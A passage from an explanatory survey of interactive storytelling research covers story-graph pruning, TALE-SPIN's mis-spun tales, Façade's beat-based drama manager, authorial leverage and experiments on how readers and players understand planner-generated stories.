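| Those that rule out more endings than an alternative would | The bandit kills the player for a coin he could steal | 52.3 million |
| Those that serve a less important goal | The guard goes back to his post instead of attacking the bandit | 30.1 million |
| Those that form a loop | A character walks back and forth for ever | 23.2 million |
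| All but one of any that remain, chosen arbitrarily | | 20.4 million |
| Those that could leave the story unable to end | | 20.4 million |

The program can remove a player's action only if the action also needs a non-player character's consent. A merchant may therefore refuse to sell, but the manager never has to make the player's gun jam.

The finished graph has 20,365,187 states. A person looking at one state per second without a break would need about 236 days to see them all. The University of Kentucky's download page, *Story Graphs*, lists the full graph, the pruned graph and a third graph used for comparison at 77 gigabytes in total. The third graph, in which the program chose the characters' actions mostly at random, is about the same size as the finished one, with 21.1 million states, so an author could not tell from a graph's size whether the characters behaved sensibly.

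A person can still check parts of the pruned graph, since it is easy to look up one state and see what each character will do there. An author can also use a program to check a precise property of the whole graph, as Ware and colleagues did in the last row of the table. After all the other pruning, a player could still reach a situation from which the story could never end. Removing the actions that led there eliminated just 10 states and 12 edges. A human reader would have had almost no chance of finding them among 20 million states, but the program found them all and so proved that an ending can be reached from every state that remains. It could do this only because someone had thought to check whether the story could always end.

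An author can also read the pruning rules, which fit on a page, but their combined effect is harder to foresee. If the program applied the rule about endings before the rule about long plans, the guard might pick up the merchant's sword and then attack with his own. In some states no rule favours one action over another, so a reader would find no reason for the program's choice. These difficulties matter beyond games, because the police training system that Fisher and colleagues are developing also uses a pruned story graph.

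### The planner's limit and the reader's

IPOCL took half a day to plan a story that takes a minute to read. The program that built the story graph finished, but nobody could read the result. Both are problems of scale, but a faster planner solves only the first. It can make the second worse, because an author who can generate more branches has more of them to review. The Automated Story Director's 2,000 contingency plans were each short and clear, but there were too many to review.

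The planner's limit is also easier to notice than the author's. A planner that runs out of time or memory returns no story, so the author knows something went wrong. But an author can approve a graph after looking at too little of it, and the game will still run.

Heuristics and pruning mostly help the planner. They tend to make the resulting story harder to explain, because the preferences that shaped it are in the search and not in the plan. Recording causal links, motives and beliefs gives the reader more information but adds to the planner's work. This trade-off isn't fixed, since Glaive tracked causal links while searching forward and was still far faster than IPOCL.

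Shorter plans and smaller casts help both the planner and the reader but weaken the story. They help less than expected when the author has to review every branch, since even four characters produced 388 million states.

Abstraction helps the reader most. If each large action in a hierarchical planner, such as a robbery, stood for five ordinary ones, a ten-event story would have an outline of two large actions. With seven choices at each point, there would be 49 possible outlines instead of 282 million sequences of events. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues think hierarchies give authors considerable power over the quality of a story. But somebody has to write the ways of carrying out each large action, and a person who approves an outline containing a robbery has not approved how the bandit commits it.

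None of these papers tested how much a person can check, so any answer is a guess. The 20 participants in the 2019 study played the game but did not inspect the graph. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no work had yet accounted for the mental effort of understanding even one planner-generated story. Researchers could test this directly by putting a known fault into story worlds of increasing size and measuring how often authors find it and how long they take.

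The older test stories came from separate projects and differ in many ways at once, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of size. *MicroTales* (Ware and Siler, 2025) defines a single fantasy world in which a researcher can vary the map, cast, items, types of action and goals. Ware and Siler designed it for comparing storytelling algorithms, but it would work equally well for finding out where human reviewers begin to miss things.

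## Could authors write, correct and steer these systems?

James Meehan accidentally introduced many faults into TALE-SPIN while he was building it, and he posted the resulting stories on the corridor walls at Yale for everyone's amusement. He called them "mis-spun tales" and gave them a chapter of his dissertation, as he recalls in an account published in *The Story of Meehan's Tale-Spin* (Wardrip-Fruin, 2006). The stories show how much it helps an author to be able to read the system's rules.

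### Stories that went wrong

In one of the three tales reprinted in Futility Closet's *Modern Literature* (2012), Henry Ant walks to a river bank where his good friend Bill Bird is sitting. Henry slips, falls in, can't call for help and drowns. The program that generated the story probably had a rule that stopped an animal in the water from speaking, but no rule that let Bill notice a friend drowning in front of him, so Bill could help only if somebody asked. The first rule is sensible, and the missing rule would have caused no problem in stories where nobody fell in.

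Another tale was supposed to be Aesop's fable of the fox who flatters a crow into singing to make him drop his cheese. In TALE-SPIN's version, the crow notices the cheese in his mouth, gets hungry and eats it before the fox arrives. The fable requires the fox to get hungry when he sees the cheese, but a rule that makes animals hungry at the sight of food also applies to the crow. In another attempt, the cheese does fall, and the crow then tries to get it back from its owner, who is himself. He decides not to trick himself and offers himself a worm instead. Joe Bear used the same methods of persuasion on Irving Bird, but here one animal has both roles. An extra precondition requiring the persuader and the owner to be different animals would have prevented this.

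A comment on Wardrip-Fruin's post describes a nastier example from Michael Cox, who used a later version of TALE-SPIN to supply stories to another program. Police come to a family's house to find out where some drugs are. They can beat a person to get information, and the preconditions for that action don't require them to believe the person knows anything. Nobody in the family knows where the drugs are, so the police beat all of them. The fault was in the model from the start, but would have been hard to notice in any story where the first person they questioned had the answer.

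In all these cases an author could trace a bad story to a missing condition or to a rule that applied too widely. Someone who had only the story could easily misdiagnose the fault. In one of TALE-SPIN's mis-spun tales, Joe Bear keeps forming the goal of bringing Irving Bird a worm so that Irving will tell him where to find a worm. The scholar Janet Murray concluded that the program knew too little about the world and that its plot structure was too abstract. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 5.6*, replies that TALE-SPIN had no plot structure. It looped because the unfinished version let characters take up a goal that had already failed. A programmer who trusted Murray's diagnosis might have added knowledge about the world instead of fixing that error.

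The printed stories were a poor guide partly because they left out most of the characters' reasoning. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 5.4*, quotes a story in which Tom offers Wilma a worm if she will tell him where some berries are. In the next sentence, Wilma is inclined to lie. Between those two sentences, the program had probably considered what each character might do and how the other would interpret it, but a reader could just as easily assume it had chosen at random.

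Other faults could not be traced to a single rule. In one story, Arthur Bear asks George Bird where to find honey. One procedure determines whether George will answer. He has nothing to gain, but the user has described him as somewhat kind, so he agrees. That procedure then calls a second one, which handles telling things to other characters, without passing on George's reason. The second procedure prompts the user to say whether George feels deceptive towards Arthur. The user answers "a lot", so George lies, even though he agreed to answer out of kindness. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 5.5*, argues that no simple change to one element would fix this kind of problem, because each procedure reasons without the others' context. An author could read both procedures and find nothing wrong with either, and the system would still produce the lie.

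Meehan remembered adding new rules "without being able to predict exactly" how they would interact with the others. He enjoyed the surprises, which were harmless because they affected only fictional characters. Explicit rules helped him find the cause of a bad story after it had appeared, but were much less help in predicting the next one. Tracing a cause this way also requires the program itself, and Wardrip-Fruin reports that the original code seems to be lost. People now study reports of it or simplified versions, such as Sack's *Micro-Talespin* (1992).

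### How Façade chose its scenes

Michael Mateas and Andrew Stern spent five years making Façade, which they released in 2005. The player visits Grace and Trip, a couple whose marriage is collapsing, and can walk around their apartment, pick things up and type anything to them. A visit lasts about 20 minutes.

The smallest unit of the drama is a *joint dialogue behaviour*, a piece of code in which Grace and Trip exchange one to five lines, with accompanying gestures and expressions. A *beat* groups 10 to 100 of these around one purpose, such as a quarrel about redecorating, and lasts about a minute. Mateas and Stern explain in *Structuring Content in the Façade Interactive Drama Architecture* that the drama manager chooses the next beat and does nothing while a beat is running.

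To make that possible, the authors attach four kinds of information to each beat, which Mateas lists in *Beyond Story Graphs*. Preconditions specify what must already have happened. Priority tests can move a beat ahead of others, and weight tests can make it more likely. Effects describe how the beat will change the tension of the story. The authors also draw a curve for the tension of the whole drama, which rises to a crisis and a climax and then falls. The manager then chooses in four steps:

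1. It finds the unused beats whose preconditions hold.
2. It keeps those with the highest priority.
3. It gives each remaining beat a probability, which depends on its weight and on how well its effect fits the next part of the curve.
4. It draws one at random according to those probabilities.

Suppose quarrels about Italy, redecorating and drinks are all available, with the same priority and an equally good fit. If the player has mentioned Italy and a weight test triples that quarrel's weight, it has a 3/5 chance of coming next and the others have 1/5 each. If the player later strays too far from the situation the beat was written for, the manager abandons it and chooses again.

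Authors can steer this part of the system quite directly. Mateas and Stern decided that Trip wouldn't be in the mood to pour anyone a drink once the tension was very high, so they didn't allow the drinks quarrel after that point. Another author could see that decision in one place and reverse it there.

But most of what the player sees comes from inside the beats. Each beat has a default sequence, which introduces the topic, sets up a conflict that forces the player to take sides, waits for a response and moves on. Hundreds of rules translate what the player types into about 30 kinds of speech act, such as praise, criticism or flirting. Other code then changes the sequence or inserts a reaction. If the player brings up divorce during the drinks quarrel, Trip brushes the subject aside and goes back to his martinis. The program also scores whose side the player is on and how far Grace and Trip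 have come to understand themselves, and uses the results to select one of five endings. An author who read only the information attached to the beats would know when a quarrel could happen, but very little about how it would go.

### Eight weeks for every minute

*Writing Façade* (Mateas and Stern, 2008) shows where the work went by expanding a small part of the drinks quarrel from four lines. In those lines, Trip asks what the player would like, suggests a martini and boasts about his skill, and Grace tells him not to go overboard.

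The player may interrupt, so Trip needs a line for returning to the subject, and the authors have to mark the point after which he needn't repeat himself. Trip also needs lines in case the player has already asked for a beer. The dialogue should also reflect two levels of tension and whether the player sides with Grace, sides with Trip or is neutral. That makes six versions, which Mateas and Stern reduced to four by treating a neutral player like one who sides with Trip. Most lines also need several alternatives so that the characters don't sound robotic when someone plays again. In one of the four versions, the original four lines have become 24. A beat has five to ten parts like this one.

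The drama contains 27 beats and about 2,500 joint dialogue behaviours, each of which took 40 to 200 lines of code. The writing took about three person-years, on top of building the software. That comes to almost eight weeks of work for each minute of a visit, and each visit uses at most a quarter of the material.

Mateas and Stern wanted players to influence the course of the story as well as get lively responses from moment to moment, but they put most of their limited time into the responses. With only 27 beats, the manager had little to choose from, and they felt they hadn't taken full advantage of it. By their own estimate, players got an immediate and specific reaction about a quarter of the time, and little or no reaction about a tenth of the time. The program failed to understand what players typed roughly 30% of the time. They also thought that a subject as large as a failing marriage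 had led players to expect too much of the characters.

The manager could play the beats in thousands of different orders, but few of these made a meaningful difference because Mateas and Stern deliberately wrote most beats not to depend on one another. Grace and Trip can argue about Italy before or after they argue about redecorating, so the authors never had to check whether either order made sense. If the first quarrel had changed what the couple could say in the second, the player's choices would have affected the story more, but the authors would have had to write and check every combination. Making the order matter less kept the system manageable, but it left the player with much less influence over the plot than they had hoped to provide.

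Unlike a story planner, Façade also gave its authors control over everything Grace and Trip could say. It arranged lines that Mateas and Stern had written and never composed new ones.

### Putting key situations in order

An author who uses a planner writes far less dialogue but has more trouble controlling the shape of the plot. Porteous, Cavazza and Charles addressed this in *Applying Planning to Interactive Storytelling* (2010), using a story world based on *The Merchant of Venice*. In their system, the author names key situations and specifies which ones must come before others. These *state constraints* resemble the islands in the Automated Story Director's plans, but with more emphasis on order.

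In Little Red Riding Hood, the goal and the island left open whether Red delivers the cake before the wolf arrives or at a reunion after the rescue. A constraint of this kind can settle that choice. If the author requires that the wolf be dead before Granny has the cake, only the reunion is possible. If the author requires instead that Granny have the cake before she is inside the wolf, the planner has to produce the early delivery. The choice used to depend on the planner's search, but now an author can read it in one line, and changing that line changes every story the planner produces afterwards.

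Constraints can also make planning faster. Porteous and her co-authors treat them as *landmarks*, a planning term for facts that must be true at some point in any successful plan, and have the planner work from each landmark to the next. In the reunion story, it would first plan how to get Granny inside the wolf (two steps), then how to kill him (one step), and then how to free her and deliver the cake (three steps). If seven actions were possible at every point, a search for all six steps at once would have 7⁶ = 117,649 possible sequences. The three shorter searches would have 49 + 7 + 343 = 399 in total. However, the planner may reach one landmark in a way that makes the next impossible. If the domain model lets the wolf eat the hunter on the way to Granny's cottage, nobody may be left to kill the wolf.

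Porteous, Cavazza and colleagues later made a visual constraint editor, so an author could order situations on screen instead of in planning code. The tool makes the author's intentions easier to see and change. It doesn't help with anything the author forgot to require, and the planner still decides how the story gets from one situation to the next.

### How much scripting does a manager replace?

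Game designers usually control a story with scripts and triggers. The game runs a prepared response when certain conditions hold, for instance when the player has the key and hasn't yet met the guard. Chen, Nelson and Mateas (2009), in *Evaluating the Authorial Leverage of Drama Management*, asked how many triggers a designer would need to write to match the behaviour of a drama manager that maximises a score.

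Their test game, EMPath, is an adventure in a dungeon of 25 rooms. It has at most ten plot points, and the manager can choose one of 32 actions or do nothing. They ran the manager through 2,500 stories with a simulated player, which produced about 22,000 examples, each pairing the story so far with the manager's next move. A learning program then summarised the examples as a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to an action. The questions covered which plot points and manager actions had already happened, and which of two plot points had come first. Each route through the tree corresponds to a trigger with its script.

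Chen and colleagues adjusted how much detail the learning program kept, making larger and smaller trees, and compared the stories that each produced. A tree with 17 nodes, counting both questions and actions, did only slightly better than no manager. The tree that came closest to the real manager had 70 nodes. The most detailed trees did worse because they reflected accidents of the example stories. In a later experiment with the same small world, the best match had 137 nodes, made up of 68 question nodes and 69 action nodes.

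A designer would be writing rules like this one from the 70-node tree. The manager should temporarily hold back the information about how to use the wax if the player didn't learn about the key's guard before getting the key, the manager hasn't already used either of two actions that hold back things to do with the wax, and someone has given the flute. The rule also depends on the answers to every question higher up in the tree. Each condition is clear, but it is hard to see why anyone would want the whole combination.

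Chen and colleagues then enlarged the game twice, to 14 and then 18 plot points, with 47 and 62 options for the manager. The best-fitting trees grew so much that a designer would have needed hundreds of edits to turn the smallest game's tree into the largest game's. With the manager, the author added eight plot points and 29 actions and extended the map. Each addition is short. The entry for getting the sword lists the quest it belongs to, the earlier plot points that give the player a reason to want the sword, and the sword's location. The entry for having a character simply hand over the sword includes the plot point this action causes and a rating of how manipulative it is, 0.9 out of 1.

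Chen and colleagues also counted how many different stories the trees produced, because a manager could save an author all this work by forcing every player through the same good story. In 50,000 simulated games, the 137-node tree produced more than 6,000 different stories. The smallest tree produced over 14,000, but smaller trees tended to produce worse stories.

These numbers are better evidence of how complicated the manager's behaviour was than of how much labour it saved. No designer tried to write the triggers by hand. A person might have found a neater set than the learning program did, or accepted a simpler game that was nearly as good. Chen and colleagues call tree size a first approximation, because two trees of the same size can be very different.

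### Leverage works both ways

Chen and colleagues define *authorial leverage* as a tool's power to let an author create a good interactive experience, relative to how complex the tool is to write for. By this definition, a large tree counts in the manager's favour because it represents scripting the author didn't have to do, but it also represents behaviour the author has never looked at. EMPath has only ten plot points, yet an accurate list of what the manager does in it is already too long to keep in mind.

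Mateas accepts the same trade-off openly in *Beyond Story Graphs*. He writes that one could in principle unroll a manager's policy into a graph of every possible story, but that the point is to keep the graph implicit so that authors can create stories they could never practically write out. Such a graph is usually impractical to read through as well.

Because one number can affect many of a drama manager's decisions, an author can correct a lot of its behavior with a small change. In Anchorhead, for example, a single reweighting changed how much two managers controlled the story. A small mistake can also have wide effects. If EMPath's author typed 0.09 instead of 0.9 for the action that hands over the sword, the manager would treat a very heavy-handed intervention as one that players would hardly notice. It might then use the action throughout the game, even though every other entry was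 correct. With hand-written triggers, a slip of the same size would normally affect one situation.

A decision tree puts the manager's behaviour into a form a person can read, but it only approximates that behaviour. Chen and colleagues found that their trees sometimes called for plot points that had already happened. The trees also left out the requirement that the manager eventually re-enable an essential plot point after holding it back. The real manager had rules against both errors. An author who relied on the tree would therefore expect errors the manager never makes, and could presumably overlook some of its actual mistakes.

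The tree could also replace the manager. Chen and colleagues suggest this because trees ran much faster during play, though building them could take days. A second advantage, which they don't discuss, is that the author could read exactly what the game was going to run. However, the author would first have to repair the invalid choices, and could no longer change the whole policy with a few short entries unless the program learned a new tree after every change.

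### Tools that show the consequences

Authors who can't foresee what a specification will do can still check the results before players see them. *Increasing Authorial Leverage in Generative Narrative Systems* (Garbe, 2020) describes several tools for this, built alongside three story systems. In one of these systems, Ice-Bound, the player activates symbols that combine to trigger events and endings. One tool displays every possible combination of symbols in a level and marks in red those for which the author has written too little. Another lets the author narrow down a problem by selecting symbols one at a time, for example "romantic", then "descentIntoMadness", then "paranoid".

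Garbe's StoryAssembler uses planners to put together stories in which the player makes choices. Its diagram of a story lets the author click on any point, highlight every path that leads there and read the text as the player would see it. The author can also see which pieces of text could or couldn't come next. This lets the author examine any point in the story without having to wait for a bad story and work backwards, as Meehan did.

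This kind of tool works best on problems someone has already thought of. A display showing which combinations have too little text will help an author find a missing scene, but it wouldn't flag the story in which the police beat a whole family, because that story had plenty of text and the program had followed every rule. An author would have to read the story and object to it.

The tools also don't remove the need to think like a programmer. Kybartas and Bidarra (2017), in *A Survey on Story Generation Techniques for Authoring Computational Narratives*, report a common complaint that story-authoring systems are too complex for the artists and other non-experts they are meant for. Storytelling Alice and Scratch make use of this difficulty by inviting people to learn programming through telling stories. The dissertation *Authorial Leverage* calls the burden of authorship prohibitively high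 and attributes it partly to the shift from writing a story to writing instructions and procedures, which remains after an author has learned the software.

Mateas and Stern doubt that there will ever be a tool for making interactive drama without programming. They think that writing interactive drama fundamentally means writing processes, and that tools which hide this limit what an author can make. To save labour, they copied and modified a code template for a beat. They say their design made authoring an interactive drama "possible, but not necessarily easy."

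If they are right, an author who can't program can check the parts of a system that look like a story, such as Trip's lines or the order of key situations, but must rely on someone else for the rules that connect them. That person needn't be the system's inventor, but most of the evidence comes from inventors. Meehan, Mateas and Stern, and Garbe all wrote for systems they had built and knew where to look when a story went wrong. An outsider working with the same rules would probably find the faults more slowly and miss more of them.

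## What could readers and players tell about the plan?

Authors could inspect a system's rules when a story went wrong, but readers and players saw only the story. When researchers tested how much each group could work out from it, readers understood fairly well how the events were connected. Some players didn't realise that a drama manager was steering them, and its designers had wanted the steering to go unnoticed.

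### How people answer questions about a story

The experiments with readers rely on QUEST, a model that the psychologist Arthur Graesser and his colleagues developed around 1990. It predicts which answers people will accept to questions about a story. *Question Answering in the Context of Stories Generated by Computers* (Cardona-Rivera, Price and colleagues, 2016) explains it with a computer-generated heist story. Ethan enters a guarded building to free a prisoner named Frank. He steals a key from the guard, unlocks the prison and lets Frank out. Frank then tells him about a crown in the vault, and Ethan steals that too.

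QUEST represents a person's understanding of the story as a graph. The nodes are states, events and characters' goals, and several kinds of arrow connect them.

| Arrow | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | An event or state to something it causes or enables | Ethan pickpockets the guard → Ethan has the key |
| Reason | A goal to the larger goal it serves | Ethan wants to pickpocket the guard → Ethan wants to free Frank |
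| Outcome | A goal to the event that settles whether the character achieves it | Ethan wants to pickpocket the guard → Ethan pickpockets the guard |
| Initiate | An event to a goal that it gives someone | Ethan opens the vault → the guard wants the vault closed |

To find answers, the model starts from the event in the question and follows only the arrows that suit that type of question. For a "why" question, it looks for the larger goals behind the event and for whatever gave the character those goals. If someone asks why Ethan pickpocketed the guard, the search reaches three answers: he wanted to open the jail, to go to the jail, and to free Frank. QUEST predicts that people will rate these answers as good and any others as bad. It also counts the arrows between question and answer, because closer answers generally get better ratings.

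Graesser's group drew its graphs by hand. A story planner records much of the same information, since a causal link resembles a consequence arrow and a frame of commitment contains a character's goal and the steps towards it. A program can therefore convert a plan into a QUEST graph. If the graph predicts how people rate answers to questions about the story, their understanding of the story partly matches the plan.

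### Three tests of the plan as a model of the reader

*Comparing Cognitive and Computational Models of Narrative Structure* (Christian and Young, 2004) reported the first of these tests. Fifteen computer science students practised moving around a virtual spaceship until they knew its rules, for example that they could raise a bridge only when the power was on. They then watched a video of a character carrying out a 20-action plan to make medical supplies and deliver them to another room. Five students rated answers to "why" questions, five to "how" questions and five to "what enabled" questions, on a scale from 1 (bad) to 4 (very good).

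Answers that the search could reach got higher ratings for all three types of question. A second measure, which Christian and Young calculated from the plan, also predicted the ratings. It combined timing, causal strength and whether the question and answer involved the same objects. The third measure, distance, predicted ratings only for "what enabled" questions. Together, the three measures explained 64% of the variation in ratings for "how" questions, 41% for "why" and 29% for "what enabled". The average was 45%, compared with 58% for Graesser's hand-drawn graphs. This was respectable for an automatic method, but the story was very simple, with one character whose every action succeeded.

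Riedl and Young tested whether readers benefit when the planner gives characters motives. They gave the same Aladdin problem to IPOCL and to a conventional planner, and 32 students from a game design course rated answers to "why" questions about the resulting texts. QUEST had already sorted the answers into good and poor.

| Planner | Average rating of "good" answers | Average rating of "poor" answers |
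|---|---|---|
| IPOCL | 3.20 | 1.19 |
| Conventional planner | 2.99 | 1.30 |

Readers of the IPOCL story agreed more closely with the model on both kinds of answer, but the differences were small on a four-point scale, and only the one for poor answers was statistically significant at the 5% level. Riedl and Young also acknowledge a confound. In the IPOCL version, the program that turned the plans into text explicitly stated what characters intended. They expected the same result without those sentences, because people are good at inferring intentions. They may be right, but the experiment can't separate the benefit of a better plan from that of telling readers more.

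Readers of the conventional story varied much more in their ratings of good answers. Riedl and Young found that people tended to accept a motive as long as nothing in the story ruled it out. The conventional planner had not given its characters any motives, so some readers supplied their own. A reader can therefore confidently explain an action in a way that corresponds to nothing in the plan.

The 2016 experiment was much larger. Forty people watched a film of the heist and supplied realistic answers to questions about each event. Another 40 then watched the film and gave 7,552 ratings to pairs of questions and answers. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues used the most common rating for each of 695 pairs. They tried three ways of converting the plan into a graph, and all three predicted the ratings. With the conversion from Riedl's earlier work, which includes characters' motives, an answer to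 a "why" question that passed the search had about eight times the odds of a higher rating as one that failed. But the study covered only one story, and viewers rated 455 of the 695 pairs as bad, so much of the model's success must have come from identifying poor answers.

In their 2024 survey, Cardona-Rivera and colleagues wrote that plans predict average human answers to this kind of question. All three tests came from R. Michael Young's research group, but they used different stories and both text and film. The tests are reasonable evidence that people who read or watch a story made from a plan understand its causes and motives roughly as the plan records them. They don't show that people reason the way the planner does. In *Towards a Process of Simulating Narrative Comprehension*, Gardone (2025) objects that QUEST tests whether a model can answer questions but leaves out the process of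 understanding the story.

### The character's reason and the planner's

None of these readers saw a plan or its alternatives. They could say why a character did something, but nobody asked them why the planner had chosen that event, and the story contained little evidence of the reason.

In the Aladdin story, Jafar falls in love with Jasmine and therefore wants to marry her. As with the villain's bribe to the President, IPOCL added the motive after the event it explains. The wedding was already in the plan when IPOCL chose, from nine ways to continue, one in which Jafar falls in love. A reader who says that Jafar married for love has understood the story, but would be wrong to think that the story contains a wedding because he fell in love.

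In a story from the 2016 study, Ethan goes to the prison to free Frank and later leaves for the switch room to open the vault. The plan has a causal link between these steps, because Ethan can't leave the prison unless he is there. But most people wouldn't say that he went to the switch room *because* he had gone to the prison. The researchers' new conversion therefore dropped causal links from one character goal to another. With the search alone, this change improved predictions for "why" questions but worsened them for "what enabled" questions.

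People take "why" to be a question about the character's own aims, so someone checking a planner would have to ask a different question.

### Playing Anchorhead twice

Players have a harder time than readers working out the manager's plan, because they see only the events that follow from their own choices. They also have more reason to care about the plan, since it affects what they can do.

The earlier Anchorhead experiments used simulated players. For *Drama Management and Player Modeling for Interactive Fiction Games*, Sharma, Ontañón and colleagues rebuilt part of the game and recruited 22 people, nine of whom had little or no experience of games. Each person played once with a manager and once without, with the order balanced across players. The researchers watched the games, then told the players which one had been managed before interviewing them.

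This manager tried to suit the individual as well as the author. After each game, players said how interesting they had found its plot points. When a new player came along, the manager looked for earlier players with a similar style and assumed that the newcomer would like what they had liked. It scored a possible story as

c × p + (1 − c) × a,

where p is how interesting it expected the player to find the story, a is the score from the author's rules, and c is its confidence in its guess about the player. When c was high, the author's rules counted for little.

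Sharma and colleagues concluded that the manager improved the experience, especially for inexperienced players. Several of these players got lost without it, and one asked whether he could quit. Experienced players were less impressed, with one finding the hints "too obvious" and another wanting them to be "more subtle". Hints could also spoil a puzzle, as when a player received help with one that an earlier player had enjoyed solving alone. These findings come mainly from interviews and observation, and the players knew which game had been managed when they gave their opinions, which may have influenced their answers.

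Two of the players noticed the steering because they could compare two games. One had the manager in his first game and assumed that its hints were part of Anchorhead. He realised that something had been helping him only when he played again and the help was missing. The other reached an ending in his first game and tried to reach it again in the second. The manager predicted that he would dislike that ending and blocked the action that led to it. Because the action had worked before, he could tell that something had prevented it, and he felt manipulated. Asked whether he would play similar games again, he said "Yes, if there are no deniers", meaning actions that block the player.

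Both players detected the manager by comparing two games. Someone who plays only once can't make that comparison and would probably take a missing object or a locked door as a fact about the world. The manager also kept a third player from reaching an ending he had disliked the first time, and he found the new ending more interesting. The method was much the same, so whether players object seems to depend on what they wanted and how clumsily the manager blocks them.

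The attempt to predict players' interests worked less well. Sharma and colleagues tested whether people who played similarly also rated the game similarly. The actions players chose and the time they took over each one had almost no correlation with their ratings. The best predictor was the list of actions the manager had taken, with a correlation of about 0.26. The researchers suggest that a manager's interventions bring out people's preferences. The interventions may also have partly determined what people enjoyed, in which case the manager was learning about its own influence as well as about the players.

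### Notes in a dungeon and styles of play

In the dungeon game EMPath, steering is easier to disguise. Sullivan, Chen and Mateas describe in *Integrating Drama Management into an Adventure Game* how the manager gives a hint by leaving a note in the next room or by having the next enemy drop one when the player kills it. It withholds information by removing a note before the player finds it. Players of adventure games expect to find notes, so they have little reason to suspect that one appeared in response to their progress, and even less chance of noticing that one was removed.

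Connecting the manager to a playable game also showed that its scoring formula ignored how long a player wandered between plot points. Sullivan and colleagues added a feature that lowers the score when important events come too far apart or too close together. They report that preliminary tests found a positive effect on players' experience, but they give no figures and don't say whether players noticed the manager. *Inventing the Future of AI for Games*, which draws lessons from EMPath, warns that it is hard to get significant results from games small enough for researchers to build. EMPath therefore offers only weak evidence that people prefer managed play.

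Other researchers adapted the story to the type of player. Sharma and colleagues describe PaSSAGE, which tracks what a player does and assigns weights to five styles of play: fighter, power gamer, tactician, storyteller and method actor. It then chooses story content to match. In a study with 101 participants, only certain groups of players found its stories more fun than fixed ones and felt they had more influence.

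PAST combined this kind of player model with the Automated Story Director, so that when a player broke the plan, the manager could choose a repair according to the player's style. Suppose two people playing the hunter in Little Red Riding Hood both shoot the wolf early. The manager might send Grendel to the one who has been picking fights and the fairy to the one who has been talking to everyone. Either repair would be easy to read as a plan, but the reason for choosing it would be in a profile that neither the player nor an author reading only the plan would see.

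### Seeing too much or too little in a program

Wardrip-Fruin named the *Tale-Spin effect*, in which a program's output makes a complicated internal process look simple. TALE-SPIN printed so little of its characters' reasoning that its stories seemed cruder than the process behind them. The opposite is the *Eliza effect*, in which people credit a simple program with more understanding than it has. The name comes from ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned its users' statements back into questions, but that some users treated as a sympathetic listener.

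Players of Façade seem to have experienced both. For *Evaluating a Conversation-Centered Interactive Drama* (2007), Mehta, Dow and colleagues had 12 people each play the game three times, once with the ordinary keyboard version and twice with versions that accepted speech. After each game, the researchers replayed video of moments when the conversation had apparently gone wrong and asked the player how they had interpreted those moments. They then compared the players' accounts with the program's logs.

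They found that players could fit many of the program's mistakes into the story. Façade was designed to encourage this. When it had no suitable reaction to something the player typed, Grace or Trip might reply "Uh huh… Anyway…" and return to their quarrel. An arguing couple might ignore a guest, so a player could take the program's failure to understand as rudeness.

This stopped working when the characters revealed how the program had interpreted the player. In one exchange, a player suggested that the couple talk in private, and Grace responded as though the player had called her uncommunicative. Mehta and colleagues found that putting such shallow interpretations into the dialogue made the experience worse. They point out that this contradicts standard practice for conversational systems that carry out tasks. If a booking system repeats the wrong date, the customer can correct it. In a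 drama, revealing the misunderstanding spoils the illusion, so designers have a reason to hide mistakes that users of a task system would want to see.

In *A Study of Interactive Narrative from User's perspective*, Milam, Seif El-Nasr and Wakkary found that players saw too little of how the story worked. They interviewed 11 students before and after a single game of Façade. Beforehand, some expected a great deal of freedom, and one said, "I'm creating my own story". Afterwards, ten of the 11 felt they had lost control of the story or had no ownership of it, and seven couldn't tell how players were supposed to influence it. One said, "I haven't done anything, I was just there." Four complained about the pace, mostly because the characters moved on while the players were still typing.

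Some of this may be the Tale-Spin effect. Players did influence the ending, but through hidden scores, so someone who didn't know about the scores could easily conclude that nothing they typed had mattered. But the players were also partly right, since Façade often misunderstood what they typed. They felt constrained but couldn't tell what was constraining them. Milam and colleagues didn't compare Façade with an unmanaged version, so their study can't show how much of the frustration came from the drama manager and how much from the language processing or the pace.

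### Feeling free

*Perceived agency* is a player's sense of being able to influence the story. According to the narrative paradox, more structure should usually mean less agency. Fisher, Siler and Ware replaced the drama manager with a person to test whether people feel less agency when there is more structure (*Structure, Agency, and Improvisation in Human-Led Digital Interactive Narrative Exercises*, 2025).

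Students played a text game about a stolen crown in anonymous pairs. One played an adventurer, and the other was the game master, who controlled all the other characters and decided whether an attack or attempted theft succeeded. The partners could communicate only through actions in the game. To measure structure, both rated at intervals how much they agreed that every action in the story was important and well integrated. To measure agency, they also rated how much they agreed that they felt free to make meaningful choices.

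In the 30 sessions with ratings, people who rated structure highly usually rated freedom highly too. The correlation between the final ratings was about 0.85 for players and 0.86 for game masters. People therefore didn't experience the two as conflicting, at least when a human was in charge. However, a student who was enjoying the game may have rated everything highly, so the result doesn't establish that either quality causes the other.

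The partners' ratings were almost unrelated. A game master could find the story coherent and full of choices when the player did not, so a designer who has only the author's judgement of a session could be badly wrong about the player's. Ratings of agency are also a poor guide to how much control someone had. One player reported a positive sense of agency in a session that allowed them only one action, travelling somewhere. In two other sessions, the player's sense of agency fell after the adventurer drank an invisibility potion without knowing that it was poisoned, but in two more, the adventurer ate poisoned food and the player's rating didn't fall. Fisher and colleagues suggest that expectations explain the difference.

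After each game, the students also explained their own actions and guessed the reasons for their partner's. They chose one or more reasons from a list that included crowning a particular character, adding conflict or suspense, and making a character realistic. The students guessed correctly only about half the time, even when a guess needed to share just one reason with the partner's own explanation. On a stricter measure, which divides the number of shared reasons by the number that either person selected, the average was 0.36.

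Game masters were somewhat better at explaining a player's actions in the periods before they reported a stronger sense of agency, though the correlation was only 0.33. The corresponding results for players were inconclusive. These students had just finished playing, knew the rules, and were guessing the motives of another person with a short list of possible goals. Players trying to work out a drama manager's aims from its actions would have fewer of these advantages, especially if they didn't know it was there.

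### Open to the author, hidden from the player

Managers of this kind were designed so that authors could read them and players wouldn't notice them. The author can inspect the plan, or the weights in the scoring formula, while the manager loses points for interventions a player is likely to notice. Sharma and colleagues counted it in their manager's favour that one player mistook its hints for part of the game, and by that standard a manager does better when players know less about how it steers them.

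Players of a horror game may want the drama manager's interventions to go unnoticed, since they have chosen to let someone else frighten them. But this complicates the test of whether a plan is readable, because a plan can be clear to the author who wrote its goals even when the player it affects can't see it. The author could correct the manager but is absent when it acts, and the player, who may know at once that something is wrong, can't object to an intervention they haven't noticed.

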